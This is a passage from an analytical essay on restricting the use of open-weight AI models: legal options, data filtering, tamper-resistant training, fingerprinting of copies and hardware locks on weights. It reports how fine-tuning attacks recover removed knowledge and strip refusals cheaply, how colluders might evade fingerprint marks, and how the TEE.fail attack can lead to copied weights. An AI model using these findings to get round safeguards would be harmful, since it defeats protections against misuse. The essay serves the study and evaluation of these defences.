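Much of the debate in 2026 concerned Chinese models such as Kimi K3. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect have stopped American companies from using their models without a licence. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions on such laboratories. That month a White House official accused Moonshot AI of training K3 on an Anthropic model's answers.

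Neither measure would remove Chinese weights from American computers, but either could change who uses them. A cloud company would probably stop offering K3 rather than risk penalties, and a bank would choose another model. Hobbyists and criminals could keep their copies with little chance of detection. A ban on a whole model is therefore likely to stop mostly lawful uses, whereas a purpose restriction is at least meant to allow them.

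Anthropic and Nvidia both opposed a blanket ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted the government to control exports of advanced chips, prevent large-scale distillation and require safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. Both companies have commercial interests here, since distillation threatens Anthropic's business and Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models. The testing proposal is still reasonable, because tests before release happen while the weights can still be kept private.

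Any American law that required permission to publish weights would face a First Amendment challenge. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people ask the government before they publish. Programmers used this argument against export controls on encryption software in the 1990s, and in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

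Weights are harder to classify as speech than source code, which programmers can read, because nobody can read a file of weights to learn what its developer thinks. A developer might reply that scientists study weights and build on them, much as they do with published data. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. When American officials license speech such as films, courts generally expect clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a judge.

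A program rather than a person sets a model's weights, which makes copyright in them doubtful. The same fact weakens the argument that the First Amendment protects the weights as an expression of a person's ideas. If courts took this view in both areas, developers would lose much of their power to restrict a published model through licences, and the government could more easily stop them from publishing one. The First Amendment is less of an obstacle to laws like the one San Francisco relied on, because fraud and selling sexual images of people without their consent do not become protected speech when someone uses a model.

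### Foreign and anonymous users

A statute applies without an agreement, but somebody still has to find anyone who breaks the law. Police can do this better than a model's developer because, with a warrant, they can obtain records from an internet provider and search a computer, where they may find both the weights and pictures made with them. But they usually need a reason to investigate, such as a complaint from a victim, and the victim of a fraudulent e-mail may not realise that a model wrote it.

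Foreign users are a different problem, because the authorities may know who they are but be unable to enforce the law against them. No American prosecutor can search the Beijing institutes behind ChatBIT, and the operator of a deepfake website may live in a country that does not cooperate with California. A court can sometimes cut off such a website by acting against the American companies it relies on for services such as payments or web hosting, but this works only while the operator wants American customers or services. A foreign military that has downloaded the weights needs neither, and its government can make the use legal in its own country.

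## Experiments on building the restriction into the weights or the data

Because the law cannot be enforced against every user, some researchers have tried to build restrictions into the weights, or into the data people feed to a model, so that a forbidden use fails even if nobody monitors it. Trained refusals are a weak limit because anyone who holds the weights can train them away, as the Heretic project's derivatives show. Newer methods are designed to improve tamper resistance, the ability of a trained limit to survive later changes to the weights.

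### Cost to the attacker as a measure

No limit in the weights can be absolute, since someone with enough data and computing power could train a new model without it. A developer can at most hope that misusing the released model takes as much data and computing power as training a new one from scratch. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) turned this comparison into a measure.

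Let P(w, n) be the best performance an attacker can reach on a forbidden task by fine-tuning the weights w on n examples, with a fixed budget for trying different settings. Let r be a set of random weights, which is what a model has before training. The attacker's advantage from downloading the model is then

advantage in performance = P(w, n) − P(r, n).

This is usually large, because a trained model learns new tasks from few examples. If a safeguard reduces it to zero or below, the download no longer helps the attacker. An attacker with plenty of data could succeed even with random weights, and in that case the download mainly saves computing power. If C(w, p) is the computing power needed to reach performance p, the saving is

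advantage in computing = C(r, p) − C(w, p).

Suppose training a model from scratch costs $100,000, and an attacker can fine-tune the released model for $100. A safeguard that makes the attack ten times as expensive raises its cost to $1,000, but the attacker still saves $99,000 by downloading the model instead of training one from scratch. Studies often report how much harder a defence makes an attack than earlier defences did, but the attack can still be cheap even when that improvement is large.

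### Leaving dangerous material out of training

One way to keep a model from helping with biological weapons is to remove the relevant texts from its training data. To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch in *Deep Ignorance*. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words.

The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from biology papers. About 92 per cent of the documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training set. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and restore harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training set. The filtering used less than 1 per cent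 of the total computing power.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark that measures knowledge related to weapons without asking for dangerous details. Always choosing the longest answer to the biology questions gave a score of 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

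The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). The filtered models resisted this far better than models with other safeguards, which earlier studies had usually broken within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles how a finished model processes a chosen topic.

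The attack was still small compared with training from scratch, using about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single run of this kind costs about $50 in rented computing. At the same price per token, the original training would have cost roughly $90,000. O'Brien and colleagues describe 10,000 steps as what their models withstood, while Maiwald and colleagues treat it as the most an attacker would need to recover the lost performance.

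The attacker's main expense may be the data. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents, part of a benchmark project that cost more than $200,000. They think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find an expert to assemble good material, though they acknowledge that nobody understands well how much effort this takes. The expense would protect the model only until someone published a suitable collection, which later attackers could reuse.

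Filtering does not stop a model from using a document the user supplies. In a test of 1,000 biology questions, the filtered models did well when they also received a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages. Someone who already has the right paper may not gain much from a model that repeats it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that human experts are better than laypeople at finding answers online, so a model without background knowledge may also make poorer use of documents in complicated work. It calls for practical studies of this difference.

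### Filtering in biological models

Data filtering is already the usual safeguard for specialised biological models, whose developers typically publish the weights. The training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) used Evo 2 as its main test model partly because of this exclusion.

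Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn to fill in missing parts of a protein from the rest of its sequence. Biologists can use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, some on all the available proteins and others on all except the viral ones.

Larger models are normally better at predicting the effects of mutations. When viral proteins were removed from the training data, going from the smallest model to the largest brought only 36 per cent of the usual improvement on viral proteins, but 99 per cent on other proteins. The filter therefore removed much of the ability it targeted, especially in larger models, and barely affected predictions for other proteins.

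The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. Performance returned almost completely at every model size, and even the most expensive recovery cost less than $80 in computing. Recovery used at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a per cent of the about 315 billion used in the original training. Unlike O'Brien and colleagues' attacker, someone restoring a protein model can find most of the relevant data in public databases.

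Recovery took more resources as the models grew, so filtering could become a serious obstacle to it in much larger ones. The evidence is limited, since the researchers trained each model only once and studied a single family of models. They also measured how well the models made predictions about viral proteins, which is several steps away from causing harm.

Models learned little about the excluded virus families from other viruses, so an attacker would need data on the particular family. This supports controlling the data as well as the models, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest restricting access to one or the other. They also describe a related technique that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of the weights during training. The developer can remove that part from the public version and keep the complete model for trusted users.

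### Training a model to resist change

Filtering removes knowledge but does not stop a model from learning it later. Henderson and colleagues tried to build a model whose weights make a chosen task hard to learn. They called it a self-destructing model, although it does not delete itself.

The developer trains the model against a simulated attacker. In an inner loop, the attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forbidden task for a few steps. In an outer loop, the developer adjusts the original weights so that the attacker's copy does worse on that task, while also training the model on a permitted task so that it stays useful. After many rounds, the weights should be a poor starting point for the forbidden task but a good one for the permitted task.

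The first test used a very small language model and a set of professional biographies. The permitted task was identifying a person's profession, and the forbidden task was identifying their gender. The researchers replaced the pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even an untrained model could learn to identify gender from ten examples. They gave the attacker 50 attempts to find good fine-tuning settings. The blocked model could still identify professions, but it learned to identify gender no better than a model with random weights, so the attacker gained nothing by downloading it. An older method, which removed information about gender without simulating an attacker's fine-tuning, gave no protection.

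The experiment met Henderson and colleagues' standard for performance, but they did not measure the computing power required. They also had to define the forbidden task in advance and collect examples of it, so the method does not protect against harmful uses that nobody has thought of.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied a similar idea to Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They called their method TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. Its objective is to choose weights w that minimise

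a × average of L(attack(w)) + b × R(w).

Here attack(w) is the model after a simulated attack, and the average covers several kinds of attack. L is small if the attacked model still lacks the forbidden knowledge, and R is small if the released model keeps its ordinary abilities. a and b set the balance between these two aims, and for biosecurity Tamirisa and colleagues used a = 4 and b = 1.

Reducing this total requires working out how a small change in w would affect the model at the end of the attack. An exact calculation may not be feasible, so the researchers approximated the effect by treating the attack as a fixed addition to the weights.

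The choice of L made a large difference. When L rewarded a high error for the attacker, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker quickly recovered. L worked better when it rewarded uncertainty, so that the attacked model spread its predictions more evenly over the possible next tokens.

TAR was tested against up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, usually 500 steps long. A random guesser would score 25 per cent on the weapons-related questions in this table.

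| Subject | Score without TAR | With TAR, before attacks | With TAR, average after attacks | General knowledge without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

Other methods for removing knowledge from a finished model did much worse. With the best of them, the biosecurity score returned to an average of 61.3 per cent. However, TAR substantially reduced the model's general knowledge, by an average of 10.6 percentage points. When the researchers used TAR to protect trained refusals instead, the gain was small. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model.

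### What independent tests found

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei, Henderson and colleagues (2024) repeated some of TAR's own tests on the biosecurity model. By then, TAR's developers were claiming resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps. Qi and colleagues ran each of three original attacks five times, varying only the random choices made during fine-tuning. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third partially succeeded. In the repeated runs, all three raised the biosecurity score above 60 per cent at least once, close to the unprotected model's score.

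The original results fell within the range Qi and colleagues observed, so they were not wrong, but an average understates the danger because an attacker can try several times and keep the best model. An attack that fails 70 per cent of the time has an 83 per cent chance of working at least once in five attempts. Five runs still cost very little compared with training a model.

The re-evaluation also found damage that the original tests had missed. The protected model often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense, and its score on school-level mathematics problems fell from 74.4 to 4.8 per cent. An earlier version of the model scored near chance on the standard biosecurity test but above 45 per cent when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in a chat format, so it evidently still had some of the knowledge being tested.

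Later defences have not solved the problem. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 settings for each combination and counted only attacks that left a model with at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. They rated how fully and convincingly the models answered harmful requests, from 0 to 1. Under the most effective attack, every model scored more than 0.74. The TAR model's highest score was 0.12 lower than that of the same model without a defence, but TAR had cut the model's general knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack.

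Some defences did help against weak attacks. After a short fine-tuning run on mostly harmless data, one model scored 0.56 for harmful answers without protection and 0.07 with a carefully adjusted defence called Booster. This could matter to the software company in the earlier example, which wants to train a model on parcel records without removing its safeguards, because Hossain and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Their experiments concern refusals, so they don't show how well data filtering holds up.

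Researchers are also working on defences against what a model may learn after release. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) examines whether a developer can stop a model from learning a particular ability from new data while keeping the model useful for other work. Henderson and colleagues attempted something similar with a very small language model, but this method is meant for large ones. Any such method will need repeated outside testing like TAR received, because a developer can't fix a weak defence in copies people have already downloaded.

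### Models that work only in an approved domain

Other researchers have tried to limit a model to one kind of input. *Non-Transferable Learning* (2021) trains a model to do well on data from an approved domain and badly on everything else. Ordinary training encourages a model to find features that different sets of pictures share. Non-transferable learning can instead reward the model for representing approved and forbidden pictures differently, so that what it learns about one set is useless for the other.

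The clearest result involved handwritten digits. An ordinary model trained on digits with coloured backgrounds recognised digits on plain backgrounds with 97.0 per cent accuracy. With non-transferable learning, accuracy fell to 14.7 per cent, not much better than guessing among ten digits. In another version, the owner adds a small patch to approved pictures, and the model works well only on approved pictures that have it.

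*Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification* (2022) describes a version for text that adds a secret key. The model performs badly on a restricted kind of text until the user supplies the key. This would let an owner publish one set of weights and give some customers more access than others, but it wouldn't limit what those customers use the access for. *Non-transferable Pruning* (2024) similarly criticises encrypted models because an authorised user with the key can misuse the entire model.

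The same paper points out a more basic weakness in earlier work on non-transferable learning. Most studies checked whether the finished model failed on forbidden data, but not whether someone could fine-tune it to succeed. That check may be enough when a customer only runs the model, but it leaves out much of what people can do with open weights.

*SOPHON* (2024) tries to close this gap with non-fine-tunable learning, which aims to make the model bad at the forbidden task and also hard to train for it. *SOPHON* found that existing non-transferable methods held up poorly against fine-tuning with labelled examples. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the work as an extension of Henderson's approach that covers small image classifiers and diffusion models, the type of image generator that includes Stable Diffusion. They had to change the method substantially before they could try it on a language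 model.

Restricting a model's domain can sometimes restrict its purpose. Suppose a farming company releases a model that recognises plant diseases, having made it hard to adapt to human faces. Police forces that want a face recognition system would gain little from downloading it. But a domain restriction can't keep a rival company from using the model on leaves, because the rival's photographs look the same as those of any farmer who is allowed to use it.

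### Data that only an approved model can use

Data owners could also apply a technical limit before sharing their data. In *Catch-Only-One*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) developed a method for altering pictures so that only one chosen model can interpret them. They call the altered pictures non-transferable examples and present them as a way to enforce purpose limitation.

The method changes the data in ways that don't affect the chosen model's output. Suppose a picture has only two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the chosen model begins by adding them. If the owner adds 5 to x₁ and subtracts 5 from x₂, the sum stays the same, and so does everything the model calculates from it. A different model might begin with x₁ + 2x₂. The same change lowers that result by 5, which can spoil the rest of its calculation.

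Real models begin with many such sums, written together as a matrix W. The owner looks for a change d for which Wd is close to zero. Since W(x + d) = Wx + Wd, the chosen model gets almost the same result from the altered picture x + d as from the original x. Another model has a different matrix, so d will usually change its result. The owner can make d large and choose it at random for every picture, as long as Wd stays close to zero.

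In a test on pictures from 1,000 categories, the model ResNet-50 classified 80.3 per cent of the originals correctly and 80.2 per cent of the pictures altered for it. Four other models scored 0.1 per cent or less on the altered pictures. The gap was smaller when the pictures were altered for SwinV2, whose accuracy fell from 80.9 to 71.7 per cent while other models scored up to 12.9 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also gave attackers unlimited altered pictures with the correct labels and let them retrain their models. On a test with ten categories, the attackers still did no better than guessing. After some preparation, altering a picture takes only about a tenth of a millisecond.

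The experiments assume that the attacker doesn't have the chosen model. If that model is open-weight, however, anyone who knows or guesses which one it is can get around the protection without training anything, by downloading the model and running it on the altered pictures. The protection therefore depends on keeping the chosen model's weights private, for example by offering only hosted access.

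Even with private weights, the method ties the data to a model, not to a purpose. For example, a hospital could alter its X-rays so that only one company's model can interpret them. The company could use that model to help doctors, and the alteration would not stop it from later running the same X-rays through the model to help an insurer set prices. People also can't read the altered X-rays, so a doctor would need the originals to check the model's answers.

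### Capability and purpose

A capability is something a model can do, such as deciding whether two photographs show the same face. A purpose is someone's reason for using it. All of these experiments restrict a capability, a type of input or the choice of model, and the restriction is meant to prevent use for a forbidden purpose as well.

The difficulty is clear if we write the model as a function, y = f(x), where x is the input and y the answer. Suppose a border guard compares a traveller's face with a passport photograph, and a secret policeman compares the same two pictures to identify a protester. They enter the same x and get the same y. Their reasons are not part of x, so no change to the weights can make the model work for one and fail for the other. (Some models add random variation to their answers, but the range of possible answers is still the same for both.)

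The developer could require users to state their purpose as part of the input, but a secret policeman could claim to be a border guard. With hosted access, the developer could at least compare the stated purpose with the account's activity over time, but nobody can do this for a model running on a private computer.

A restriction in the weights can therefore work only to the extent that the forbidden use needs a capability that permitted uses don't. Some restrictions meet this condition better than others.

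| Forbidden use | Capability a developer could try to remove | Permitted uses that might suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Specialised knowledge of dangerous pathogens | Some vaccine and public health research |
| Surveillance | Matching faces | Unlocking phones, finding missing people |
| Harassment | Writing insults and threats | Fiction, training content moderators |
| Commercial use | None | Not applicable |

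Biological weapons are the best case for filtering training data, because most people never need the specialised knowledge involved. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in only a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as writing abuse. They found that models other researchers had trained on data without toxic text were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data. A model can insult someone without knowing any rare facts, and the words used in threats also appear in ordinary novels.

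Research-only and non-commercial terms are the hardest restrictions to build into the weights or the data. A university and a drug company can ask the same question about the same protein, and the correct answer is the same for both. Google DeepMind therefore could not have trained AlphaFold 3's weights to enforce its non-commercial terms. To enforce such terms, an owner needs either information about who is running the model or control over where it runs. Fingerprints in the weights may help with the first, and some researchers propose secure hardware for the second.

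## Tests of tracing copies and of locking weights to approved hardware

Suppose a developer releases a model for non-commercial use, and a start-up later sells access to a chatbot that it says it trained from scratch. To show that the chatbot is derived from its model, the developer needs a fingerprint, a trait that derivatives inherit and unrelated models lack. It can be a pattern that ordinary training left in the weights, or an unusual response that the developer deliberately trained into the model before release.

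### Comparing weights

The developer's task is easiest if the start-up has published its weights. Training usually starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with very different weights even if they behave alike. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, and a program can detect what remains of the original.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared eight fingerprinting tests on 149 versions of seven well-known language models. The two best tests examined the weights directly. In at least 98 per cent of comparisons, they rated a derivative as closer to its source than an unrelated model, even when the derivative had been fine-tuned or merged. Fingerprinting also helped reveal that a student group at Stanford had plagiarised MiniCPM, a Chinese open-weight model, according to Shao and colleagues.

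These results are for text models. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that weight-based tests designed for text models were much less reliable on models that also handle other kinds of input, such as images.

### Comparing answers

If the start-up keeps the weights on its own servers, the developer can examine the chatbot only by sending it questions. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for this situation. The tester gives both models the same short prompts, chosen so that the next word is hard to guess, and counts how often the models continue with the same token. If the models agree on m of T prompts, their similarity is m/T.

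This number means little by itself, because unrelated models also agree sometimes. The tester therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with several control models that are not its parents. The test identifies the suspect as a derivative only if it agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with any control.

On two collections with more than 600 models in total, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the derivatives, and 90 to 95 per cent of its positive results were correct. Using more questions helped it find more derivatives but also led it to flag models that were similar for other reasons. Two medical models, for example, may give similar answers because they were trained on similar texts. Accuracy also depended on the choice of controls. With only four random controls in the more varied collection, fewer than one in ten positive results were correct.

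Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use multiple-choice questions instead. They select 40 questions that the source model consistently gets wrong in an unusual way, because shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. They ask each question with the options in four different orders. In one example, a fine-tuned version of a Qwen model chose the same answer as its source on 39 of 40 questions, while a separately trained Qwen model did so on 10.

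The table shows how many derivatives the tests found when the researchers set them to flag 1 per cent of unrelated pairs.

| Tests | What the tester needs | Derivatives found |
|---|---|---|
| Two best weight comparisons in *SoK* | Weights | 94.3% and 99.2% |
| Four query-based tests in *SoK* | Answers | 22.7% to 35.6% |
| Stemma | Answers | 87.8% |
| Four older query-based tests, compared with Stemma | Answers | 7.1% to 19.4% |

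Nikolić and colleagues' test is among the four that did badly compared with Stemma. It was at a disadvantage because the researchers often queried the source model as a raw text predictor and the suspect model as a chatbot. When they queried both as text predictors, Nikolić and colleagues' test distinguished related from unrelated models slightly better than Stemma overall, although Stemma still did better when false alarms had to be rare.

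Neither team tested its method against someone trying to evade it. Stemma takes its questions from a public collection, so the start-up could train its chatbot to answer those questions differently. Zhang, Safronov and Martin warn against using a Stemma score as the sole basis for enforcement.

A developer can get stronger evidence by recording the order of the model's training texts. Models tend to remember later texts better, and *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed that derivatives inherit this pattern. The test checks whether the suspect model predicts the later texts better. If the developer shuffled the texts before training, an unrelated model should show no such pattern except by chance, even if it was trained on the same collection. The developer can therefore calculate exactly how likely an unrelated model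 would be to match the order as closely. This probability was at most about one in 100 million for all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned models tested.

### Why half the suspects may be innocent

Suppose a developer checks 1,000 models, 10 of which are derivatives of its own. Its test detects 95 per cent of derivatives and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

| | Derivatives | Unrelated models | Total |
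|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Flagged, on average | 9.5 | 9.9 | 19.4 |

The test flags about 19 models, and about half of those are innocent. Its false alarm rate is low, but innocent models outnumber derivatives 99 to 1. For the same reason, the accuracy reported in Nikolić and colleagues' study, where 90 to 95 per cent of accusations were correct, might not carry over to a search of a whole model-sharing site. In their larger collection, 383 of 531 models were derivatives, so there were few innocent models to accuse.

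A positive result from the same test is much stronger evidence if the developer already has a reason to suspect one model, such as the internal name that pointed to Composer 2's origin. If the model was as likely as not to be a derivative, a positive result raises that probability to about 99 per cent. After a broad search, the developer could run a different test on the 19 flagged models. This would rule out most of those that are not derivatives, unless the same similarity in training data caused false positives in both tests.

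### Marks that identify a recipient

A developer can also train a model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) choose a plausible answer that the model would rarely give, because training it to give a random word damages it more. They added 24,576 of these question-answer pairs to a Llama model with 8 billion weights without much loss of general performance. When they added 8,192 pairs and then fine-tuned the model on Stanford's Alpaca examples, more than 60 per cent survived.

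The developer can limit false alarms by choosing each answer at random from k candidates and keeping the choice secret. An unrelated model then has at most a 1/k chance of giving the marked answer. If the developer asks M questions, the chance that an unrelated model gives more than m marked answers, where m is above M/k, is at most

exp(−2(m − M/k)² / M).

With 100 questions and three candidate answers to each, an unrelated model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving more than 60 marked answers. The developer needs many marks because using one as evidence may reveal it to the start-up, which can then block that question.

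Other marks are less durable, and results depend on the experimental setup. In *DNF* (2026), one older type of mark disappeared completely after fine-tuning, while a type based on rare tokens survived in full. In *KinGuard* (2026), a version of the rare-token type was unreliable after fine-tuning, and merging the model with another quickly erased it. *KinGuard*'s own marks survived merging almost completely.

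With a gated download, the developer could put different marks in each recipient's copy. If a copy then appeared on a torrent, the marks would show which recipient it came from. The person who leaked LLaMA apparently left a personal download link in the torrent, but a more careful leaker would have removed the link.

Three recipients could try to defeat the marks by comparing their copies and refusing any question that the copies answer differently. Nasery and colleagues therefore give each mark to a random selection of copies, so that the three probably share some marks that they cannot find by comparison. In a simulation with 2,048 recipients, each copy had a 24.3 per cent chance of getting any particular mark. With 2,048 marks in total, three colluders would share 2,048 × 0.243³ ≈ 29 on average, while an innocent recipient would have only about 7 of those 29. The developer identifies the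 recipient whose copy matches most of the marks it detects. In the simulation, this almost always found one of the colluders when there were more than 2,048 marks.

The number of marks needed rises steeply with the number of colluders, and the study did not test collusion combined with fine-tuning. Simpler marks may fail sooner. *BlackCATT* (2026) found that adding a different mark to each copy was not enough to catch colluders when several participants had trained a model together.

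A mark can identify which copy leaked but not who leaked it, because the copy may have been stolen from its recipient. Tracing a copy to its recipient also requires the developer to give each recipient a separately marked copy. If everyone downloads the same file from a public page, the marks can show that a model came from that file but not who passed it on.

### Models trained on another model's answers

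Distillation is harder to trace because the new model learns from the original's answers and need not contain any of its weights. Shao and colleagues counted a model as a derivative only if it inherited much of the source's weights. In their good results for distilled models in *SoK*, the tests therefore recognised the model that someone had trained further, not the one that had supplied the answers.

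A mark in a model's answers can carry over to another model trained on them. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) put a statistical pattern into the text that two models generate and trained another model on 40,000 of their texts. A detector recognised 79 to 81 per cent of the new model's texts, compared with 1.3 to 1.4 per cent when the training texts came from unmarked models. The developer has to add this pattern before anyone copies the answers.

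Without such a mark, even a clear resemblance may be hard to interpret. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) points out that developers may already have distilled most leading models from one another. A start-up's model could therefore resemble the developer's because both learned from a third model.

### From origin to use

Even a perfect tracing test shows only where a model came from. This may be nearly enough to enforce a duty to credit the original, like the one in Kimi K2.5's licence. For a non-commercial restriction, the developer also needs evidence of business use, which an advertisement or invoice may provide. But most licences with behavioural-use clauses allow derivatives, so proving that a model is a derivative does not prove a breach.

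The developer cannot send questions to a model that a company runs only internally. If a former employee supplies a copy of the weights, a fingerprint can confirm their origin, but the developer still needs records or witnesses to show what the company did with them.

Tracing is most useful when the forbidden use leaves public text. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested whether a developer who suspects that a social media account is using its model could confirm this from the posts alone. By repeating the last part of the original training several times with the texts in a different order, they could identify a model from a few hundred tokens. A method that took less computation needed several hundred thousand. If the posts were harassing someone, they would be evidence of the forbidden use as well as the model's origin, but the developer would still have to find out who ran the account.

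### Encrypted weights on attested hardware

Developers can also try to control where a model runs. They can distribute encrypted weights and release the decryption key only to a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the recipient, but keeps the key.
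2. The recipient starts a server with suitable chips. The processor encrypts the protected memory with keys that the rest of the computer never receives.
3. The chips produce signed reports that identify them as genuine and show which software the server has loaded into the protected area. This step is called attestation.
4. The developer's computer checks the signatures and compares the software with the approved version.
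5. If everything matches, it sends the key through an encrypted connection, and the approved software decrypts the weights inside the protected area.
6. The recipient can send in questions and receive answers, but cannot copy the weights.

The protection slows models somewhat. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models with and without it on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. With the protection on, a well-configured system produced about 1 to 3 per cent less output, but standard software could produce 30 to 40 per cent less. Training was 10 to 13 per cent slower. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in good results, and they did not test security.

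*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found a larger slowdown on an older Nvidia H100 chip. Two models produced 18 and 21 per cent more text in the same time without the protection. Users also waited 22 to 28 per cent longer for the first word when it was on. These slowdowns are probably acceptable for a valuable model. Attestation need not add to them, since *EnclaveX* (2026) measured no further slowdown from its own attestation software.

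The hardware is already in commercial use. Wang, Waqas and Smith ran their tests on a machine that anyone can rent from Google Cloud, and Microsoft and Amazon also offer confidential computing for AI. Customers mainly use these services to keep their data or models secret from the cloud company. It is unclear whether any developer has used the technology to enforce a purpose restriction on weights it gave to others.

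### Recipients with physical access

A hardware lock is harder to enforce against the recipient than against a cloud company, because the recipient may own the server. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published an attack called TEE.fail, which SecurityWeek says requires physical access to the machine. The attacker must place a small device between a memory chip and the motherboard and take control of the operating system. The attack takes three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), and the device costs about $1,000, according to the blog Unmitigated Risk.

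The TEE.fail attack can extract the secret keys that chips use to sign their attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker could send the developer a false report from an unprotected computer. The developer's computer would accept the signature and send the key to decrypt the weights, which the attacker could then copy. SC Media reported that Intel and AMD did not plan to release a fix.

A dishonest recipient with its own server has everything it needs for this attack, and one leak would be enough for the developer to lose control of the weights, as happened with LLaMA. The developer could reduce the risk by approving only machines in the data centres of cloud companies it trusts, but the recipient would then have to rent those machines and depend on the cloud company.

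### What a lock can check

While the lock holds, it can enforce several kinds of limit.

| Limit | How the lock could enforce it |
|---|---|
| Who may use the model | The developer gives the key only to approved organisations |
| Where it may run | The developer approves particular machines |
| How much anyone may use it | The approved software counts requests, or the key expires |
| Why someone uses it | No direct check |

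A lock could, for example, restrict AlphaFold 3 to university computers and limit the number of predictions, but it could not detect whether a professor wanted a prediction for a publication or for a drug company.

The approved software could also filter questions or send records to the developer, much as a hosted service can, and this might help against obvious abuse. But a hospital that runs a model on its own server to keep patients' details private may not want the developer to see its questions.

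### What researchers would lose

Locked weights are not an open release, even if anyone can download the encrypted file. The recipient depends on the developer for the key and may lose the model if the developer closes down or stops renewing access. Open-source principles include the freedom to study a program, change it and distribute the changed version, and the lock prevents all three unless the developer permits them.

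This removes much of researchers' reason for wanting the weights. They could not examine how the model represents a concept, merge it with another model, or fine-tune it to see whether its safeguards survive. Independent tests like those that exposed TAR's weaknesses would need the developer's cooperation. Even measuring the model's speed would be harder, because Nvidia's chips disable some timing and profiling tools in confidential mode to prevent leaks.

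Locks would also make it harder to detect copying by other developers. If the start-up locked its own weights, outsiders could no longer use the weight comparisons that found more than 94 per cent of derivatives, and would have to rely on the chatbot's answers.

A developer could let researchers run approved experiments inside the protected area, much as NHS England let researchers work on patient records without taking them away. This would preserve some outside research, but the developer would decide whether to approve experiments on its own model, including those that might embarrass it.

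## The record of staged release

Even if developers lose control of the weights after release, they can choose when to release them and to whom. In a staged release, the developer expands access in steps, to more people or to more powerful versions of the model. Each step should produce information about harm or give other people time to prepare before the next one begins, because otherwise the developer has only postponed the release.

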